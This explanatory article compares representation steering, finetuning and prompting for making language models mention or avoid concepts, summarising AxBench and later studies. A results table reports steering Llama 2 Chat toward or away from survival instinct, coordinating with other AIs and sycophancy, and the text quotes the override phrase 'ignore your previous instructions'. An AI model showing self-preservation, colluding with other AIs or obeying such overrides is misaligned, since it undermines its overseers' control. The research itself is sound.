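# Why representation steering has trailed prompting at introducing and suppressing concepts in language models

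## Two ways to make a model mention or avoid a concept

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its users often want to control what its responses contain. For example, a company may want every response to mention its product, or no response to mention a rival's. Prompting does this by adding an instruction to the text the model reads. Steering changes the model's internals instead. Representation steering edits the numbers the model computes while it runs, and weight steering edits the weights, the stored numbers it uses to compute them. In this field, a concept is anything a response can contain or lack, whether a topic such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a rule such as "use only capital letters".

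If a user asks "What are some herbs I can dry out?" and the model must mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every response, a good response names rosemary, thyme and sage and also mentions the bridge, perhaps by warning against drying herbs in air as damp as the fog around it. A response that leaves out either the herbs or the bridge fails. The question comes from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which pairs it with a different concept, positive sentiment. The bridge is the example concept that *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses to explain its benchmark of steering methods.

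### From text to activations

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens into each token's list, and a feedforward network then transforms each list separately. The layer adds its results to the lists it received, and the running sum across layers is called the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is that token's activation, usually written h. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

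An activation is a long list of numbers. It has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, one of the models steered in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), and 4,096 in a typical model with seven billion weights. If the question about herbs is nine tokens long, such a model holds nine of these lists at every layer, plus one more for each token of the response.

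A model trained only to predict the next token might continue the herb question with three more questions about herbs, as a web page would. Developers therefore use instruction tuning, which trains the model further on instructions paired with good responses, and often on human judgements of which response is better. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) studies Llama 2 Chat, whose instruction tuning also taught it to adapt its responses to a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's message. Nearly all comparisons between steering and prompting use instruction-tuned models, so prompting has the advantage that developers trained these models to follow instructions.

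### The bridge by prompt, by vector and by weights

The simplest system prompt for the example is a single sentence, which Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* (2025) words as "when answering, always mention golden gate bridge". In AxBench, Wu and colleagues had a second language model write the prompt. They told it to demand references to the concept even where these seem out of place, and allowed it to add examples. For positive sentiment, it wrote a full paragraph, including advice on what to do if the user asks about the weather. Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged. The instruction's tokens have their own activations, and attention carries information from them into each token of the response, in amounts that the layers recompute each time.

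With a steering vector the model receives the herb question and nothing else. At one chosen layer, for each token, a program replaces the activation:

h → h + αw

Here w is the steering vector, a fixed list of numbers as long as h that points towards "Golden Gate Bridge", and α sets its strength. The layers above then process the altered activation as if the layers below had produced it. Researchers differ on which tokens to steer. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector only to tokens after the user's prompt, while Wu and colleagues, in their work on training objectives, add it to all prompt tokens and at every step of generation.

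The experimenter adjusts the steering factor. In some papers this is α itself. In AxBench, α is the factor times the direction's largest reading on a set of test texts, which makes factors comparable across concepts. The choice of factor matters a good deal. When Wu and colleagues steered a model's explanation of natural selection towards positive sentiment, the concept did not appear at a factor of 0.2. A factor of 1.0 produced an explanation full of sunsets and birdsong, and a factor of 1.2 produced cheerful prose about picnics with no biology in it.

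Weight steering starts from example responses that mention the bridge and trains the model on them until it mentions the bridge unprompted. Full finetuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of the matrices that hold them:

W′ = W + αAB

A and B are thin matrices, and their shared inner dimension r is the rank, the number of independent directions in which the correction can act. For a model with activations of 4,096 numbers, a square weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-8 correction has about 65,500, and a steering vector has 4,096. LoRA multiplies the layer's input x by AB, so the size and direction of the change can differ between tokens, whereas a steering vector makes the same change to every token.

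Representation finetuning (ReFT) sits between the two. It has as many trained parameters as LoRA but edits activations, and only those of prompt tokens. The edits affect the response because attention reads from the prompt. The strongest variant, LoReFT, picks out r directions in the activation h and replaces h's coordinates along them with new values computed from h. The 2025 experiments used r = 4 and edited the first five and last five prompt tokens at four layers. AxBench groups LoReFT with the finetuning methods, although it works by steering representations.

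### Where a direction comes from

Steering with one vector presupposes that a concept corresponds to a direction among the activations, so that moving along it makes the concept more prominent in the output. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the behaviours for which researchers have found such directions. The cheapest way to find one is the difference in means. Collect texts that contain the concept and texts that lack it, run both through the model, and record the activations at one layer. With H⁺ for the activations from texts with the concept and H⁻ for the others, the direction is

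w = (1/|H⁺|) Σ h⁺ − (1/|H⁻|) Σ h⁻

that is, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Three tokens from texts about the bridge have activations (4, 5), (5, 7) and (3, 6), with mean (4, 6). Three tokens from other texts have (1, 1), (0, 3) and (2, 2), with mean (1, 2). The difference between the means is (3, 4), which has length 5. AxBench rescales such vectors to length 1, giving w = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a token in the herb question has activation h = (2, 1). The dot product of h and w measures how far h lies along the direction. Here it is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, close to the 2.2 for the mean of the other texts. Steering with α = 5 moves the activation to (2 + 3, 1 + 4) = (5, 5) and raises the dot product to 7.0, close to the 7.2 for the mean of the bridge texts. With α = 10, the activation becomes (8, 9) and the dot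 product 12.0, well above the 8.6 of the highest bridge token in the sample.

Other methods find w differently. A linear probe is a classifier that learns to tell activations with the concept from those without it, and the direction along which it separates them serves as w. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few active features out of many thousands. Each feature has a direction, which can serve as w. Gradient descent can also train w directly, adjusting it step by step until the steered model gives high probability to example responses that contain the concept. The choice of what to reward during training matters, and researchers disagree about it.

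### Introducing and suppressing

Introducing a concept means making the response contain it while still answering the user. Suppressing a concept means keeping it out, even when the user's request invites it. For example, a user might ask for a famous sight in San Francisco, and the model has to help without mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. With a steering vector, the obvious way to suppress a concept is to make the coefficient α negative. If subtracting the vector worked exactly as well as adding it, there would be no need to treat the two tasks separately.

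The two-number example already shows a difficulty. Subtract the vector with α = −5 from the bridge token (5, 7) and from the herb token (2, 1). The bridge token's reading drops from 8.6 to 3.6, still above all three of the texts without the bridge. The herb token's drops from 2.0 to −3.0, far below all of them, although it had nothing to do with the bridge in the first place. A fixed push takes no account of how much of the concept is already there, a limitation that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out for the difference-in-means method. An alternative is to remove the component of h along w wherever it is positive:

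h → h − max(0, h · w) w

This brings both tokens to a reading of 0. That is still not quite neutral in the example, since ordinary text averages 2.2. Wu and colleagues use this operation when training for suppression and add the vector when training for introduction. At test time, however, they suppress by subtracting the vector.

For some concepts, it is also unclear what lies in the opposite direction. Turner and colleagues could use hate or indifference as the negative example for "love", but the Golden Gate Bridge has no opposite.

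Measurements on the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 Chat show the asymmetry. Panickssery and colleagues built a vector for each of seven behaviours and asked the model 50 multiple-choice questions about each behaviour with the vector subtracted, without it, and with it added. Each score is the average probability the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Subtracted | No vector | Added |
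|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

On the first five behaviours, adding the vector moved the score at least twice as far as subtracting it. For refusal, subtracting moved it further, and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) both operations lowered the score. The starting scores explain part of this, since a probability of 0.22 has little room to fall and one of 0.78 has little room to rise. But hallucination and immediate reward both start near the middle of the scale, and their effects are lopsided too. So how well a method introduces concepts is weak evidence of how well it suppresses them.

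### Why researchers wanted steering to work

Prompting is easy and needs no access to a model's internals, so steering needs some other advantage. Turner and colleagues noted that prompts have limited reliability, and suspected that models have some abilities no prompt can elicit. They gave the example of a model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It may have the mechanisms for both eloquence and mathematics, but if its training text never combined them, it will correctly treat eloquent mathematics as improbable, and there may be no prompt that elicits it. Adding vectors might activate both mechanisms at once.

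An experimenter can also inspect a direction in a way that isn't possible with a finetuned model, by multiplying it by the matrix that turns activations into token probabilities and reading off the tokens it favours. For a direction that Wu and colleagues produced for business terms, the top three were "investment", "asset" and "financial". Changing the factor adjusts the strength of steering directly, whereas a prompt can be adjusted only by rewording it. A program can also remove the vector at any moment to restore the original model. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes steering from other ways of adapting a model because its changes are local and reversible. Another hope was that steering would be more secure than prompting. A user can try to override a system prompt by typing "ignore your previous instructions", because both are part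 of the same input, but a vector adds no instruction to the input for the user to countermand.

Saving computation is a weaker argument for steering, though papers on steering often make it. Stanford NLP calculates that for a model with seven billion weights and a context of 4,096 tokens, a 400-token steering prompt adds about 0.24 per cent to the computation for each new token. A vector adds less, but it can't save more than that 0.24 per cent.

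The idea of controlling a network by adding a vector came from work on images. By 2016, researchers could shift a generated face along a "smile" direction. In language, Dathathri and colleagues used a separate classifier to adjust activations in 2020, and Subramani and colleagues trained steering vectors by gradient descent in 2022. Activation addition, which Turner and colleagues published in August 2023, needed no training. They ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through a model, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference to the activations for new inputs. A vector for weddings made GPT-2-XL use wedding words in more than 90 per cent of its completions, against about 2 per cent without it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that Ilharco and colleagues did similar arithmetic on weights in the same year. Contrastive activation addition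 followed in December. Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs where Turner and colleagues had used one, which reduces noise in the vector. On four of their seven behaviours, the vector alone raised the score more than a system prompt asking for the behaviour. The test questions offered only the answers A and B, however, and the vectors came from questions of the same form.

The public first encountered steering in May 2024, when Anthropic let anyone talk to a modified copy of Claude 3 Sonnet for 24 hours. Anthropic had used an SAE to find a feature in the model that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and had turned that feature up in the copy. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When Willison (2024) asked it for names for a pet pelican,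 its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". Anthropic stressed that it had neither used a system prompt to tell the model to play a part nor finetuned it. The demonstration did not measure how well the responses still helped the people who asked, or whether a one-line system prompt would have done better. In early 2025, AxBench compared steering with prompting on hundreds of concepts, and prompting did better.

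## How far steering trailed prompting when first compared at scale

Before 2025, most papers on steering tested a few methods on a few behaviours, so it was hard to tell how a steering vector compared with a good prompt. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues compared steering, finetuning and prompting on the same test, using the instruction-tuned versions of Google's open models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have roughly two billion and nine billion weights. The best finetuning method did about as well as prompting on the smaller model, but no other method came close to prompting on the larger one.

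### The test

The concepts came from GemmaScope, a set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that Google had released for the Gemma models. The website Neuronpedia lists a short description of each SAE feature, written by a language model. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions each for layers 10 and 20 of the 2B model and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model. The descriptions include "References to rental services and associated equipment" and "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts". About two thirds concern ordinary text, and most of the rest concern code. Few are as vivid as the Golden Gate Bridge, and some would be hard to work into an answer about an unrelated subject, such as herbs, by any method.

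Each concept has 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the half with the concept by responding to instructions such as "Why do some people select private schools over public schools?" with a request to include the concept. The other half are Gemma's ordinary responses to other instructions. The examples cost less than one US cent per concept. Difference in means and the linear probe use both halves, while LoRA, LoReFT and full finetuning train only on the responses with the concept. Prompting uses none of these examples, only a prompt that GPT-4o-mini writes from the concept's description.

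The test used ten instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a public set of user requests, and Gemma answered each in at most 128 tokens. Wu and colleagues ran every vector at 14 steering factors from 0.2 to 5.0, chose the factor that scored best on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five. Prompting and finetuning have no steering factor and were run once on each instruction. If anything, this favours the vectors, because nobody searched over 14 versions of the prompt.

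### The score

GPT-4o-mini also judged the responses, giving each one separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates the concept, how closely it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. Wu and colleagues first tried a single question that covered both instruction and concept, but the judge usually didn't penalize a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. They added the fluency rating because a model could otherwise score well with disconnected words related to both the concept and the instruction.

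The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. With c for concept, i for instruction and f for fluency,

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, where an ordinary average would give 1.67. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2. If any rating is 0, the score is 0. For example, a perfect answer about drying herbs that never mentions the bridge gets ratings of 0, 2 and 2, so it scores 0, where an ordinary average would give 1.33. Because a low rating pulls the harmonic mean down sharply, a method can't make up for a missing concept with good prose, or for an ignored question by mentioning the bridge more often.

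When the task was to explain natural selection with positive sentiment, the prompted model compared evolution to an artist chiselling a sculpture, then explained beak shapes. It scored 1.5, from ratings of 1, 2 and 2. Steering with an SAE feature at a factor of 4.0 made the model describe natural selection as a successful event with a good turnout and praise the variety of the "attendees". This response scored 1.2, from ratings of 1, 1 and 2, partly because the judge rates whether a response is on topic, not whether it is correct. A third method produced unstructured strings of words such as "people", "happy" and "music", and scored 0.

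### The results

Along with the benchmark, Wu and colleagues introduced a steering method, rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1), which trains one vector w both to detect a concept and to produce it. For each token in a text, the method computes a reading h · w, where h is the token's activation, and sets negative readings to zero. It then averages the largest few readings, multiplies w by that average, and adds the result to every token's activation. Training adjusts w so that the model, with this addition, gives high probability to the example responses. A penalty pushes the remaining readings towards zero, so that w responds to few tokens. At test time, w is used like any other steering vector.

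The table gives each method's average steering score, out of a maximum of 2. Scores at single layers are rounded to two decimals. "SAE, chosen by detection" uses the feature that best separates training examples with the concept from those without it. The supervised steering vector is trained only to make the example responses more probable. Principal component analysis looks for the direction in which activations vary most, and linear artificial tomography does the same by comparing random pairs of tokens.

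| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning | 0.64 | 0.71 | – | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.239 |
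| SAE | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.165 |
| SAE, chosen by detection | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.127 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.026 |

Since the three ratings are whole numbers, a single response can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. An average below 1 means that some responses scored zero, and it sets a minimum for how many. That minimum is about 10 per cent of responses for prompting, 76 per cent for difference in means (even after the search for the best factor) and 83 per cent for SAEs.

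Prompting's lead was also consistent across concepts. Wu and colleagues compared each method with the SAE concept by concept, counting a tie as half a win. Prompting won 94.5 per cent of these comparisons and ReFT-r1 won 81.8 per cent. Difference in means won only 58.7 per cent, although its average score was nearly 50 per cent higher than the SAE's.

The gap depends heavily on the model. This table shows prompting's score minus each method's, averaged over the two sites in each model.

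| Method | Gap on 2B | Gap on 9B |
|---|---|---|
| LoReFT | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Full finetuning | 0.04 | – |
| LoRA | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Difference in means | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| SAE | 0.55 | 0.91 |

On the 2B model, the finetuning methods and ReFT-r1 were close to prompting, while difference in means and SAEs were far behind. On the 9B model, every other method trailed prompting by at least 0.3. The gaps widened almost entirely because prompting's score rose from 0.71 to 1.07. Difference in means stayed at 0.24 and SAEs at 0.17, while LoRA and ReFT-r1 scored slightly lower on the 9B model.

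Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. A prompt doesn't act at any particular layer, yet prompting scored 0.70 in one 2B column and 0.73 in the other. Each column has its own 500 concepts, so a difference of about 0.03 can arise from the choice of concepts and from chance. It is therefore unclear whether prompting or LoReFT did better on the 2B model. The result for full finetuning is even less certain, because limited resources kept Wu and colleagues to 20 concepts on the smaller model. But the 0.3 gap on the 9B model is ten times as large as this noise, and it appears at both layers.

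Neither a better choice of layer nor more training data would have closed the gap. Steering worked better at the earlier of the two layers in each model, and at layer 20 of the 9B model difference in means scored twice what it did at layer 31. But even at the earlier layers alone, difference in means averaged 0.31 and ReFT-r1 averaged 0.63, well short of prompting's 0.89. When Wu and colleagues varied the number of training examples for ReFT-r1 from 6 to 144, on ten concepts, its scores at the earlier layers rose with more examples and then levelled off.

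The comparison also included clamping, the kind of SAE steering that Anthropic's published work mostly uses. Clamping sets a feature's activation to a chosen value, whereas the standard method adds a multiple of the feature's direction. Clamping averaged 0.088, about half the score for addition. This suggests that the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration was a poor guide to how well a typical feature steers, though it doesn't contradict the demonstration, which used a different model and one striking feature.

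### Detecting a concept and producing it

By the usual test, most of the steering methods had found good directions for their concepts, so a failure to find them doesn't easily explain steering's weak scores. AxBench also measures how well each method can tell whether a text contains a concept. Wu and colleagues tested this on about 72 texts per concept, including some difficult ones that use a related word in an unrelated sense. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher reading than a random text without it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. For prompting, they asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how strongly the concept was present.

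| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Difference in means detected concepts slightly better than prompting but steered only about a quarter as well as prompting. Its advantage in detection was larger when concepts were rare, as they are in ordinary text. Wu and colleagues added negative examples until only about 1 per cent of the texts contained the concept, and scored each method by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of detections that are right and the share of true cases found. At layer 10 of the 2B model, difference in means scored 0.711 and prompting 0.444. Good detection on this data is not a great achievement, though,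 because the words alone are often enough to identify the concept. A classifier that only counts words reached an AUROC of 0.914.

The SAE results show most clearly that better concept detection doesn't guarantee better steering. Wu and colleagues suspected that the labels on the SAE features were sometimes wrong, so they searched for the feature that best separated the training examples. The detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. The linear probe detected concepts as well as any method but steered worse than an SAE feature picked by its label.

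The two-number example from the previous section shows how this can happen. Its bridge tokens were (4, 5), (5, 7) and (3, 6), and its other tokens were (1, 1), (0, 3) and (2, 2). The first number is at least 3 for every bridge token and at most 2 for every other token, so the direction (1, 0) is a perfect detector. Now suppose that the first number tracks whether a text is travel writing, and that the later layers use only the second number when they raise the probability of words about the bridge. Adding any multiple of (1, 0) leaves the second number unchanged, so the model becomes no more likely to mention the bridge. A direction can detect a concept through anything that tends to accompany it, but it can steer the model toward the concept only by changing something that the later layers use to produce it.

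*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, 2025) found that some SAE features mainly capture patterns in the model's input, others have a recognisable effect on its output, and few score highly on both. Discarding the features with a weak effect on the output improved SAE steering by a factor of two to three, which Arad describes as competitive with supervised methods. If the same improvement applied to the AxBench average, SAEs would score between 0.33 and 0.50, above difference in means but below ReFT-r1. Choosing features well would therefore recover a good part of what SAEs lose, but leave most of the gap to prompting.

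Another AxBench experiment gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues trained a model to predict the ReFT-r1 vector for a concept from its description alone, and tested it on concepts it had not seen. At layer 20 of the 9B model, the predicted vectors detected concepts almost as well as the trained ones, with an AUROC of 0.965 against 0.966, but their steering score was 0.466 against 0.630. The team also learned a mapping from the 2B model's vectors to the 9B model's. The mapped vectors detected concepts slightly better than vectors trained on the 9B model, with an AUROC of 0.974, but steered worse, scoring 0.541. Small errors in a vector's direction barely affect detection but weaken steering considerably.

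So a method can find a direction for a concept without being able to control the output with it. Training for steering alone did not guarantee control either, since the supervised steering vector was trained only to make the example responses more probable and had the lowest steering score of all. Its published sample was already gibberish at a factor of 0.2, the smallest that Wu and colleagues tried, so the whole range of factors may have been too strong for it. ReFT-r1, which was trained for both detection and steering, was the only vector method to score above 0.3 on average. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that learning the two jointly may be the way forward. However, they chose the training settings for the vector methods by detection and those for the finetuning methods by steering, which may have lowered the vector methods' steering scores.

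### Comparisons by other researchers

Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered a tool called Auto Steer that finds SAE features from a plain description such as "be funny". The tool generates texts that do and don't fit the description, looks for features that distinguish them, and sets a strength for each feature. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) compares Auto Steer with prompt engineering on two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The test used 14 descriptions, some harmless and some relevant to safety, and 171 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. It measured how strongly the requested behaviour appeared, how coherent the responses were, and how many questions the model answered correctly.

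Auto Steer did change the model's behaviour, scoring 3.33 against a baseline of 2.98, but performance became substantially worse. AxBench's harmonic mean is designed to mark down this kind of result, which would look like a success if only behaviour were measured. The Auto Steer result supports AxBench's ranking with a different tool and a different family of models, one of them far larger than either Gemma model. It covers only one commercial tool and 14 behaviours, so on its own it carries less weight than AxBench.

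Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, report results more favourable to steering. They asked 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion weights, to summarise chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers, and tried to control the topic, sentiment, reading level and toxicity of the summaries. For each property they built a difference-in-means vector, usually from 100 pairs of contrasting texts, and added it at strengths of up to 5 in either direction. For comparison, they added a phrase to the instruction, such as "emphasizing positive outcomes and optimistic viewpoints". They tested each setting on 250 articles and used separate classifiers to measure the property and the quality of the text.

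The table shows the effect of encouraging each property in the smallest Llama model, which has one billion weights, on news articles. Reading level is a US school grade, and lower is better because the aim was to simplify the text.

| Property | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Vector, strength 1 | Vector, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic score | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment (−1 to 1) | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
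| Reading level | 12.6 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

At strength 1, the vector did about as much as the prompt. At strength 2, it had a much larger effect on topic and sentiment, but the text got worse. Braun and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate summaries steered for reading level on a scale from 0 to 1. Fluency was 0.98 without steering, 0.93 at strength 1 and 0.45 at strength 2. Faithfulness to the source went from 0.93 to 0.92 and then to 0.69. Prompting had almost no effect on quality. In one example, the source article reported that Finnair had to retract a claim that it didn't fly over Ukraine after criticism on social media. With the vector for positive sentiment at strength 1.5, the summary began by reporting that the airline "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers".

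Steering's advantage also shrank with model size, from stronger control than prompting in the smaller models to about equal control in the larger ones. Larger models responded more to both methods, but prompting improved more. The change from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B in AxBench was in the same direction, although difference in means did not come close to prompting at either size.

The two studies' results probably differ for several reasons. Braun and colleagues used prompts of a few words, whereas in AxBench GPT-4o-mini wrote a full prompt for each concept, often with examples, so steering had a weaker baseline to beat in the summarisation study. The properties also differ, since sentiment and reading level can affect every sentence of a summary, while AxBench tests concepts such as references to rental equipment in an answer about something else. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering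 suits broad properties such as style or sentiment but doesn't replace prompting for complex and specific instructions. They also report control and quality separately, and their figures at strength 2 would look much less impressive under a combined score.

AxBench tested prompting and steering separately, but the two can be combined. Braun and colleagues found that the combination gave stronger control than either method alone for every property and model they tested. With Gemma 3 12B, an encouraging or discouraging prompt plus a vector at strength 0.5 moved average sentiment to about 0.5 in the intended direction. The vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for a similar shift. The lower strength does little harm to the text, and GPT-5-mini rated fluency at 0.99 at strength 0.5, compared with 0.69 at 1.5. The combination could also produce toxic summaries that remained readable, which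 the vector alone could not do reliably.

The benefit of combining prompting with steering fades as the vector gets stronger. Beyond strength 1, the combination reduced summary quality more than the vector alone when the target was a topic, and adding the prompt no longer gave much more control over sentiment. Braun and colleagues therefore recommend the combination at moderate strengths, where they found the best balance between control and quality.

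## How much of the gap comes from the benchmark

Some of the choices Wu and colleagues made in building AxBench may have put steering at a disadvantage. Different choices could have changed the ranking of the steering methods or narrowed the gap between steering and prompting. Critics of AxBench have mostly shown that the ranking can change, but the size of the gap depends on the best steering vector, which in AxBench was ReFT-r1. It trailed prompting by 0.45 at layer 20 of the 9B model and by 0.67 at layer 31.

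### Labels written for SAE features

GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the Neuronpedia labels that AxBench uses as concepts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such labels are biased towards single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. For example, a feature that responds to persuasive writing might get a label about the word "should".

A wrong label lowers scores only for the SAEs. An SAE feature exists before anyone labels it, and the judge scores the steered response against a language model's guess at what the feature means. The other methods start from the label, because GPT-4o-mini wrote their prompts and training examples to match it. Narrow or awkward labels make the task harder for every method, but they may affect steering more than prompting, since Braun and colleagues found that steering suits broad properties such as sentiment.

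The list of concepts helps the SAEs, because every concept on it comes from an SAE feature. The SAEs may have been at a disadvantage on the 2B model, however, because Wu and colleagues steered its instruction-tuned version with SAEs trained on the base model's activations. This mismatch probably matters little, since SAEs scored about the same on the 9B model, where SAEs for the instruction-tuned version existed.

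Arad argues that AxBench steered with the wrong features, and proposes choosing features by their effect on the output. The test starts from the 20 tokens that a feature's direction favours most. Arad runs the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the feature turned up strongly, and finds the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens. With p for that token's probability, r for its rank and V for the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the quantity of interest is

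P = (1 − r/V) p

The output score is P with the feature turned up minus P without it. One feature at layer 22, which promotes "hair", has an output score of 0.81, and at a suitable strength it makes the model write about a girl in a crowd with messy hair. Another, at layer 8, responds strongly to the word "primary" but has an output score of 0.000005. Turning it up far enough makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

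Arad then steered the 9B model on AxBench's concepts and discarded features with low output scores. The table compares the results with Wu and colleagues' published scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, AxBench | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SAE, Arad, no filter | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SAE, Arad, output score at least 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| SAE, Arad, output score at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
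| Difference in means, AxBench | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| ReFT-r1, AxBench | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| LoRA, AxBench | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Prompting, AxBench | 1.08 | 1.07 |

Arad reports a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's SAE scores. Compared with Arad's own unfiltered scores, the strictest filter improved SAEs by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the gain preceded filtering and may come from how the two papers set the steering strength. Arad scales it by the largest feature activation on the prompt, while AxBench uses the steered feature's own highest recorded activation.

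The filtered scores are also not directly comparable to prompting's. Each AxBench concept belongs to one feature, so a filter that discards features also discards concepts. The 0.55 is an average over the remaining concepts, while prompting's 1.08 covers all 500. Prompting might also score higher on the remaining concepts. Even at face value, the filtered scores change the ranking of steering vectors more than the gap to prompting. The filtered SAEs overtake difference in means at both layers, but ReFT-r1 is still the best vector at layer 20. At layer 31 the SAEs overtake ReFT-r1, which reduces the gap between prompting and the best vector from 0.67 to 0.60.

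### New labels for the same features

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) replaced the labels with the topic tags that users give their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law and physics. For each SAE feature, Jørgensen and Hansen computed the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and predicted a tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They scored the predictions against the users' tags with a version of F1 that penalises false alarms heavily. For a tag that appears on 1 per cent of posts, a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. This method favours features that stay active throughout a post over features that react to a passing mention. They dropped rare tags, as well as features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches.

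Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma-2-9B with the matched features at layers 17 and 32, on 20 AlpacaEval instructions per feature, and rated the responses as in AxBench. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt for each tag. For several forums, the SAE features scored roughly 0.6, about the same as AxBench's LoRA. Prompting also scored higher than in AxBench, probably because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to work with than a typical Neuronpedia label, and it stayed ahead of the SAEs. They write that SAEs are still not fully competitive with prompting, although their subtitle claims that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines".

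On the concept rating alone, the features had nearly caught up with prompting, so most of the remaining gap must come from relevance and fluency. For example, with a "China" feature turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave this answer 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0. With an "alcohol" feature turned up, the model answered a question about how to say "good evening" in French with "Bonsoir" and a reminder to drink responsibly. That answer scored 1.5.

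Part of the gain came from choosing better features. Even with the old Neuronpedia labels, the features Jørgensen and Hansen chose steered better than random ones. The output-score filter added little, so matching features to tags was enough to find ones that steer well. This is puzzling, because choosing features by detection did not help at all in AxBench. One possible reason is that AxBench rated each text by a feature's single highest activation, so a feature that reacts to one word could be chosen, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen looked for features that were active across the whole post. They also had large collections of human writing, while AxBench had 144 examples per concept.

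Their test is easier for SAEs in that it includes only concepts for which the SAE turned out to have a well-matched feature. The results therefore don't measure how well SAEs would do on whatever concept a user wants, such as the name of a new product. They also could not get SAE features to steer well in another model, Llama-3.1-8B.

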